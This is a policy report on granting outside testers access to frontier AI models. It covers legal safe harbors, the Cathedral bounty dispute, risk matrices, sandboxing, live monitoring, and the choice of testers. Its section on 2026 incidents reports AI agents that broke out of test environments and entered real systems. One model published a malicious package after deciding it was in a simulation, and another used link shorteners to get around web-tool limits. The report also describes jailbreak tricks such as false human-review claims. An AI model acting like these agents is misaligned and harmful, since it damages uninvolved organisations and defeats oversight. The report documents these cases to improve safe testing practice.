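In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The act as passed has no defence for good-faith research, so written consent from whoever controls the system is the main protection. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to outlaw intentional access "without right" that gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Access authorised by the system's owner falls outside that offence, but national laws vary in what else they permit.

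Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to sue independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring a released model, if the evaluators meet conditions such as responsible disclosure. The promise doesn't cover uninvited researchers with ordinary accounts.

### What Cathedral was allowed to do

A dispute in October 2026 shows that even testers in an authorised programme can disagree with the company about what it authorised. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. They got in through flaws in third-party business software, and the exposed information included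 meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Cathedral was testing the company's computers rather than its models, but the legal questions are much the same.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software, and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The same article says that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access that day.

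Both sides could be partly right, since Cathedral could have opened very few files and still left some of its activity out of its report. Anthropic's disclosure policy, which may differ from its bounty rules, limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw. People could disagree about whether that means stopping at a single salary record or also checking whether the same flaw exposes Slack. The 2024 model text would have required Cathedral to stop at the first confidential record.

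Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His opinion suggests that the finding was valuable, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Each side also has a reason to favor its own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a dramatic break-in is good publicity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic would benefit from playing down a breach. A safe harbor that let either company judge good faith would be hard to trust here.

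Anthropic could authorise Cathedral to enter Anthropic's accounts, but not to attack the software suppliers' own servers. Neither news account reports whether the suppliers had agreed to anything. Bounty rules should specify whether outside software is included and list the products whose makers have given permission.

Testers who use AI agents also need a complete log, because an agent can open hundreds of files before anyone looks at what it is doing. If Cathedral and Anthropic had agreed beforehand to keep such a log and show it to an outside arbitrator, the arbitrator could have checked how much data the agents opened and what Cathedral left out of its report.

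## Security risks of relaxed access and how they are controlled

A developer that relaxes its safeguards for a tester takes on security risks as well as legal ones. Suppose the small security firm in the ten-day test receives the developer's model with the hacking filters off. One of the six named testers could keep some of the attack code for personal use. Someone could steal a tester's key, or a former employee's key could still work on day eleven. The firm could leak what the model wrote, or the tricks that get past the developer's filters. The model could also attack a real company while working as an agent, as several models did in 2026.

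### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to categorise such risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. In all, 39 experts took part, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. The report covers companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government testers.

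Google funded the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders can expect. The conclusions don't obviously favour it, since they reject blanket restrictions and make developers responsible for all the technical controls. The taskforce distinguishes seven risks:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.
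- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone steals a tester's password or key.
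- Access persistence: access outlasts the authorised period and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk and to weaponisation. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash marks combinations they consider inapplicable.

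| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
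| Settings such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

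The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because a change lasts and affects everyone who uses that version afterwards. A dash in the matrix doesn't always mean there is no danger. For example, the matrix has a dash for stolen credentials under tools and outside connections, but Hurel and colleagues elsewhere list stolen credentials among the risks of that kind of access.

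The report calls its ratings "merely indicative". Only 16 of the 47 have a citation, mostly to research rather than incidents. The ratings for stolen credentials and lingering access have none, so they rest on the experts' judgement. Both problems are familiar from ordinary computer security, though. The report gives a real example of every risk, but most of these examples have little to do with outside testing. The example for manipulation is WormGPT, a tool for criminals made by retraining a model that anyone could download.

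The matrix is also less useful for relaxed safeguards than for other kinds of access, because it has no row for a model whose safeguards the developer has already removed. Sending requests to a helpful-only model presumably falls under "requests and answers", which would give it the same medium rating for weaponisation as using an ordinary account. The taskforce concentrated on what people might do and set aside harm from a model's own misbehaviour. Developers began disclosing incidents of such harm two months after RUSI published the report.

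### Dishonest testers and stolen keys

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. The developer can vet testers, give access only to named people, and apply the principle of least privilege, giving each person only the access their task requires. For a hacking test, the developer could switch off the hacking filters and leave the biology filters on. Testers then can't follow an unexpected lead into another subject without asking, and in a short test they may lose a day waiting for the answer.

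Vetting does not stop a thief from using an honest tester's key. Hurel and colleagues cite a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce databases. The tokens let them copy large volumes of customer data without breaking into Salesforce itself.

Someone who stole a key to a helpful-only model would need it only briefly. Using the hypothetical figures from earlier, five attempts would give them a 92% chance of at least one success, so an alarm that takes an hour to reach a person would probably come too late.

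It is therefore better to make a stolen access key useless. The taskforce recommends multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, which a thief can't copy over the internet. The developer can also accept requests only from the tester's network, but then the tester can't rent extra machines outside it to finish on time. The taskforce also suggests assessing a tester's security before granting access, which could exclude a small firm with AI expertise but no security staff.

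### Leaks of answers and methods

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the taskforce's closest example of a restricted model leaking through people the developer had approved. Hurel and colleagues class it as accidental exposure, although the upload was presumably deliberate. In their other, smaller example of a leak through a partner, a contractor left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no evidence that anyone misused it.

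Most testers never receive the weights, but their notes can be dangerous too. Government testers got past early versions of Anthropic's filters by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the text and by breaking harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces. They also built software that turned weak jailbreaks into strong ones. If someone had leaked the human-review trick before Anthropic fixed it, anyone with an account could have tried it.

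To prevent leaks, a developer can provide an environment from which testers can't export anything, or have them work on its premises. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries use document review rooms, escorts and bans on wireless connections from visitors' devices. On-site work makes it harder for testers to use their own software or ask an absent colleague to check a result. It also requires the developer's staff, and Charnock and colleagues note that those with the right experience may be too busy.

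These controls don't stop people from remembering what they learned. A firm that tests models for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A developer can ask for a confidentiality agreement, or for staff who don't work on a rival's model, but the second request is hard for a team of six to meet.

### Agents that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases.

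Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. These six runs were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. They used Irregular's test environments, where Claude had internet access by mistake and the prompt told it that it was in a simulation without internet access.

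The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data that should have required a token or payment. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

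| Case | Safeguards | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Hacking safeguards off | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access to a real system |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Filters and monitoring off, safety training on | Open by mistake | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Filters and monitoring off, safety training on | Open by mistake | Published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems |
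| Unreleased Claude research model | Filters and monitoring off, safety training on | Open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Hacking filters off | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions, no evidence of real-world harm |
| Claude cases disclosed in October 2026 | Not stated in Anthropic's introduction | Real websites, during tests and internal use | "Minimal real-world impact", according to Anthropic |

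In the three July incidents, the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. The research model realised that the machine it had entered belonged to an unrelated cloud account and ended the attack. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

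Mythos 5 went furthest. It found setup instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that didn't exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To register with PyPI, the public library of Python software, it needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. A real security company's scanner later installed the package, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it stole that way to get further into the company's systems.

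Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions. This is plausible because the filters block the writing of attack code, but Anthropic doesn't describe testing it. It could run the transcripts through the filters and publish how early the filters would have blocked the model. The three models still had their safety training, so the incidents also show that trained refusal gives little protection when a prompt presents an attack as an exercise.

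In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed two faults in the models: they tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This matters to anyone planning a test because a well-configured network fixes only the operational part. Anthropic has since engaged METR to conduct an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

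### Isolation, monitoring and stopping a test

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company has asked of every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the tester runs the test in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that can connect only to the model's API. The API key stays outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take it. The tester checks this configuration before every evaluation.

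The tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester checks whether the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Faulty instructions caused this problem in some of AISI's runs.

Anthropic also wants prompts to instruct the model, for example not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. If the model has instead been falsely told that there is no internet, it has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation.

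These checks take time. If the firm in the ten-day test spends two days trying to break its own sandbox, it can do only 12 runs per task instead of 16, and the chance of missing an ability that shows up once in ten attempts rises from about 19% to 28%. The firm could avoid most of this loss by testing the sandbox with the earlier version of the model, although a more capable final version might escape in a way that the earlier one did not.

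Some tests need the internet, and Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of bounds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is building finer network controls into its simulated networks and will require its staff to justify internet access each time. A list of permitted websites wouldn't have stopped an AISI agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public project on GitHub, because GitHub is an obvious site to permit for downloading tools. The network would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block posting to it.

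AISI's case also shows why someone should watch a test as it runs. Its agents began taking unauthorized actions on 25 July, but its security team noticed nothing until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic now asks testers to run a live monitor that checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the limits of the exercise and ends any run that breaks them.

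Automatically stopping test runs can distort the results. In a hacking test, the most successful runs are also the most likely to trigger the monitor. If the monitor wrongly ends some of them and the tester counts these as failures, the model will seem less capable than it is. The tester should report stopped runs separately and have someone read them to see which were false alarms.

After a real alarm, everyone needs to know who may stop the test and how. AI Security Institute staff ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Isolating a machine rather than wiping it preserves evidence. Cancelling the model's key helps but may not end the harm. The package that Mythos 5 published kept infecting computers without any further answers from the model until PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour.

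Anthropic later went beyond these practices with its September rule on blocking classifiers. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This prevents Claude from submitting forms to real agencies during a test, but Anthropic then has to judge a browsing agent on copies of websites.

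### Logs and testers' secrets

To catch a dishonest tester, a developer needs to see what the tester asks. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing sessions and looking for suspicious patterns in requests. But those requests contain the tester's private test questions, so some testers ask for zero data retention, which leaves the developer nothing to review.

Testers need to record a model's answers as evidence, but developers worry that a competitor could use a large enough collection of those answers to train a copy of the model. The taskforce suggests a contract clause that forbids "distillation-style" logging. Such a clause would be hard to enforce, because a large set of transcripts looks the same whether it is kept as evidence or as training data.

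As a compromise, the developer could record who sent each request, when and from where, without keeping the text. This would expose a thief using a stolen key from another country, but not an authorised tester who adds a few questions of their own. Another compromise is in Anthropic's August practices, where the tester runs the monitor and the developer doesn't have to read anything unless the monitor raises an alarm. That works well against a misbehaving agent but badly against a dishonest tester, because the tester controls the monitor.

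A tester could also keep the full log and send the developer a daily cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In a dispute, an outside arbitrator could check the log against the hashes and compare the number of entries with the developer's count of requests. The tester's questions would stay private unless there was a dispute, but nobody would catch misuse until after it happened.

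The 2026 incidents are also a reason to keep logs for longer than most testers would like. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Under the terms suggested for the ten-day test, the developer would have deleted its copy after 30 days. If the tester had kept no copy either, no one could have warned the affected organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. It would be safer for the tester to keep a sealed copy for a year, as long as the tester can protect it from theft.

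### Ending access and restoring safeguards

A developer that relaxes safeguards for a tester usually leaves them on for everyone else by exempting particular accounts or serving a separate model. To restore the safeguards, it has to remove every exception it made, which means canceling keys, closing test accounts, shutting down the helpful-only version, deleting any copies the tester fine-tuned, and taking the tester off the list of accounts exempt from bans.

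People forget to remove access when a test ends, so Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, an end-of-test checklist and a search for dormant accounts. Automatic expiry has a small drawback, because it may interrupt a run if the test takes longer than planned. According to the taskforce, access to the computing infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a connected tool could also get back in after every key has expired.

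After a tester's key expires, the filter exemption may still apply to any ordinary account the tester keeps. To check, the developer can try the old keys, which should fail, and then send forbidden requests from each remaining account. It should look at the filters' own verdicts, because the model may refuse a request even when a filter is off. In the invented example, the filters let through 5% of harmful requests, so about five in 100 should pass. If 50 pass, some part of the exemption is probably still in place. The developer also needs to check account monitoring, for example by seeing whether a series of violations from a test account still produces a warning.

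Some damage can be repaired. A developer can fix its filters so that a leaked jailbreak stops working, as Anthropic did with the false claims of human review. The AI Security Institute worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the people the agents had contacted. If an agent steals an organisation's passwords, the organisation can change them, but it can't undo the copying of its data.

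No later fix makes a dangerous answer, such as a working method for producing a pathogen, less useful to someone who has read it. A contract can require the tester to destroy every copy, as the taskforce recommends, but the developer cannot confirm that none remains. Model weights are just as hard to recover. Meta couldn't withdraw LLaMA from the computers of people who had downloaded it. For the most dangerous tasks, the developer and the tester could agree to have specialists score the answers on the developer's premises and take away only the scores, but nobody outside could check the scoring later.

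## Who decides which testers get access

The risk of theft, leaks and runaway agents gives a developer good reason to be careful about who tests its models. But the developer is also being judged, and it usually chooses the testers, decides which safeguards to lift for them, and sets how long they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers currently grant access to non-public material through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

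### The evidence for favouritism

A developer that wanted a favourable result could pass over a known critic, invite a lenient tester back, or give a sceptic less time and a model with stricter safety filters. Most of the available evidence shows only that developers have the opportunity and motive to do this.

Midjourney's suspensions of the artist Reid Southen are the clearest case of a company acting against a critic, but Southen was using an ordinary account and had never applied to be a tester. METR has acknowledged challenging few redactions partly to stay on good terms with the companies, which is evidence of a tester adapting to developers, even if no developer asked for it. Access has also been uneven. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but in 2025 it worked with OpenAI for about three months, using models that CyberScoop describes as "stripped of any guardrails".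 The developers and the kinds of work differed, so the gap is weak evidence of favouritism.

Developers do not always drop testers who criticise them. METR criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but Anthropic still engaged it later that year to investigate the hacking incidents. However, METR is well known, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it. A developer can stop answering a little-known critic's emails without anyone else noticing.

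Lists of rejected applicants would help, but they could be hard to interpret. Suppose 20 equally skilled people apply to a developer, and ten of them have criticised it before. The developer invites ten people, only three of them critics. This suggests bias, though a random draw would pick three or fewer critics about 9% of the time. Showing a pattern would take records from several developers or several years, and someone would have to judge whether the applicants were equally skilled.

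Selection can also skew the results even when everyone acts in good faith. Staff who need a tester quickly call people whose work they know. Those people may be former colleagues or use methods much like the developer's own. A group of honest testers chosen this way could all overlook the same flaw.

### The developers' case for discretion

Developers can cite past failures as a reason to limit access. Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company gave it to approved researchers. A government institute and a specialist security firm ran the 2026 tests in which agents reached real systems. If organisations with that much expertise can lose control of a test, giving the same access to everyone who asks would probably cause more accidents.

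Staff time also limits how many testers a developer can support. Suppose, hypothetically, that each tester given relaxed safeguards takes 80 hours of staff time for setup, supervision and discussion of the results. Ten testers would take 800 hours, and two hundred would take 16,000, or about eight people working full time for a year. Many of those people would otherwise be improving the safeguards.

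Developers also have reason to care whether testers are competent. A tester who sets up the software badly may report that a model lacks an ability it has, and the public may believe the report. The developer often knows best what expertise a test needs, such as a virologist's experience with a particular kind of laboratory work.

These are good arguments for limiting the number of testers and setting requirements for them, but weaker ones for letting the developer decide whether its own critics meet those requirements. They are also much weaker when a tester asks only for protection from bans. For example, a sociologist testing for racial bias from an ordinary account never handles an unguarded model and needs almost none of the developer's time.

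Responsibility is a harder problem for anyone who wants to take the choice of testers away from developers. If an outside body picks a tester who then leaks a dangerous method, the public will still blame the developer. Whoever chooses the testers should therefore also be accountable for what they do.

### Company selection at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the two parts of the External Red Team Alliance, a programme the company set up in July 2026. Microsoft made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents to support their existing safety research. It is also building a network of specialists who will take part in red teaming, covering languages, regions and technical fields that its own staff may not know well enough.

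Pistorius (2026) reports that Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were this size, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total.

The gifts don't require any results, so a lab can publish something unflattering without breaking any condition. A lab hoping for a second gift may still be tactful, but $25,000 pays for only part of a researcher's salary, so the pressure is probably mild. The selection is harder to assess because Microsoft didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the 18 labs.

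The announcement also doesn't mention relaxed safeguards or protection from bans. With more money, a lab can send a model more requests, but it will meet the same refusals and filters. The specialists may get deeper access when they work directly with Microsoft's red team, but if so, the company will have chosen them too.

### Universities and nonprofits that vouch for testers

A 2024 proposal would have developers let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers. Institutes similarly nominated participants for Singapore's second contest, but its organisers could safely accept anyone nominated because the models were open and the secrets had no value.

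With a closed model, the developer could still exclude critics by rejecting the places where they work. But rejecting a whole university is more conspicuous than ignoring one researcher, and the university is better able to complain.

Universities are well placed to make part of the decision because they know who works for them and can discipline anyone who breaks the rules. Many already have committees that review research on human subjects before it starts, and a similar committee could ask why a project needs the filters off. But few departments are equipped to protect a helpful-only model from theft, so delegating decisions to universities suits protected accounts better than relaxed safeguards.

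A nonprofit could vouch for people such as Southen who have no institution, but it would need money to check them. If the money came from developers, the nonprofit would have its own reason to avoid trouble. Universities can have this problem too, since 18 labs now have gifts from a company whose products they might want to test.

### The European code and the Commission's powers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose their testers, within some limits. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

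Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They can skip independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a four-week public call as an example of a reasonable search.

After releasing such a model, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, with the same exception for models shown to be similarly safe. This includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Developers must publish their criteria for judging applications and may set stricter ones for the less protected versions. A rejected critic can compare her qualifications with the criteria, but the developer still applies them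 and decides how many evaluators are enough.

Signatories promise not to sue these evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate by technical means over testing or published findings, which should rule out account bans. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

It isn't clear how this fits with Anthropic's September 2026 rule that outside evaluations must run with blocking classifiers on. Anthropic could argue that a helpful-only model behind active classifiers is still the model version with the fewest mitigations, because the classifiers are separate programs. An evaluator could reply that the classifiers are also safety mitigations, and that they hide what the code is meant to let evaluators see.

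The AI Act lets the European Commission go further than the code by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and its enforcement powers were in effect by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would use these powers. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) comments on the draft for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

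The draft would let the Commission demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission, not the developer, would choose the evaluators and the settings. Employee-level access seems to include any helpful-only version that staff use, but Uuk wants the rules to explicitly allow evaluators access to the model both with and without its safety mitigations.

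The Commission could also order the developer to turn off logging that would reveal the test. Uuk supports this because a developer that could watch the test might adapt the model's behaviour to it. But without those logs, the developer couldn't notice a thief using an evaluator's key, so the Commission would have to watch for that itself.

Under the draft, an expert's independence depends on shared ownership, management and staff, and on contracts over the previous 12 months. Uuk considers this too narrow. The EU's medicines agency excludes experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. Uuk would bar evaluators with any current tie to a developer of general-purpose models, including research funding and free computing. That could rule out researchers at the labs Microsoft funds. But Uuk would also let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, accepting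 less independence because so few others are qualified.

The draft doesn't specify how long an evaluation should last or require the Commission to publish its findings. Uuk asks for published summaries and a formal way for independent researchers to submit evidence. Without these, the Commission could learn a great deal about a model without outside researchers learning anything or gaining better access.

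### Auditors with a professional regulator

Financial auditing offers another precedent. A company chooses and pays its auditor, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can discipline auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards.

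They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. The developer could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. These assurance levels are separate from the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues:

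- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

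Readers would learn more from a published grade than from the words "independently tested". Under the proposal, a finding would also expire when its assumptions no longer hold, which makes sense for safeguards that developers keep changing. For example, an auditor's verdict on a filter should lapse when the developer replaces that filter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably so that someone is still responsible if a careless auditor causes harm. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers earn protection by following rules of engagement that the developer usually writes, whereas Brundage and colleagues would have the profession set the standard. This takes power away from the developer, but it favours people who know the profession's practices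 and can afford to follow them, so Southen might not have qualified.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could perform such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Accreditation would protect the public from incompetent auditors, but it could also make it harder for new auditors to compete with established ones. As long as developers pay for audits, accredited auditors still have a reason to please them. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

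### The American accord on audits

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Commitments on controls, audits and oversight don't by themselves entitle a tester to a helpful-only model or keep anyone's account open. An auditor of internal controls can read procedures and interview staff without sending the model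 a request.

Auditors could still help limit favouritism without learning anything dangerous about the model. They could check whether a developer has written criteria for choosing testers, whether it followed them, and how many applicants it turned away.

### A critic with no institution

Southen's case is useful for comparing these arrangements because he had a serious finding but no institution behind him, and the company didn't want to hear from him.

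| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What Southen could have expected |
|---|---|---|
| Company selection | The developer | The company could ignore him without giving a reason. |
| Delegation | A university or nonprofit the developer trusts | He would need a nonprofit to vouch for him. |
| EU code | The developer, using published criteria | He could apply, but copied images probably aren't a systemic risk. |
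| Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission could appoint him, but he couldn't demand it. |
| Professional oversight | The developer, from accredited auditors | He would need accreditation, or proof that he followed professional practice. |

None of these would have guaranteed him an account. The EU code and professional oversight might be more helpful to a biosecurity firm with a good record, whose work fits the risks and methods they were designed for. Someone like Southen could most reliably test the product by doing so without asking permission.

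### Covert testing by the US government

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO triggered safeguards on every platform and got around them with common techniques.

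*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They started with prewritten prompts from published sources. When these failed on all four platforms, they improvised in response to the answers. They began on free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a platform produced nothing feasible.

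GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. It tested each platform once and did not reveal which one produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Investigators then consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that they found mistakes, such as misplaced roads and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target. GAO still judged that someone could probably carry out the plans, though it didn't claim that an attack would succeed.

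A covert test measures how the product responds to a customer the developer doesn't recognise. The developer can't choose the tester, prepare for the test or exempt the account from bans. GAO could therefore observe whether enforcement would come in time, which AISI couldn't do when OpenAI had turned bans off for its testers. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

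OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and judged that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. OpenAI's count and GAO's verdict could both be right, because a few bad answers may be enough for a plan, or a plan may be assembled from answers that each look acceptable. In the second case, a safeguard that checks one answer at a time would miss the plan, as would a test that measured only the share of harmful requests refused.

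GAO's result is less informative about how often such attempts succeed. One success in one test of a platform is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5% on that platform. Four successes in four independent tries at the same task would put the rate above about 47%, but GAO's tests covered different platforms and scenarios, and one persistent team ran them all.

The test also can't show what the models could do with their safeguards off, which layer failed when GAO got through, or how much difference AI made. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a comparable team working on the same scenarios with only a search engine.

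Google also objected that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. GAO withheld the details from the public to prevent misuse and shared its findings with companies that asked. GAO could make later tests easier to check by giving each company the full transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The company could then replay them against each layer separately to find which had failed, as long as it had kept the same version of the model and its filters.

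Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI risks in January 2027. Congress could ask GAO to repeat the tests regularly to see whether the companies' changes since the spring have worked. A private researcher would find this harder, because she would be breaking the developers' rules and could lose an account she needed for other work. GAO lost only an undercover account that it had finished using.
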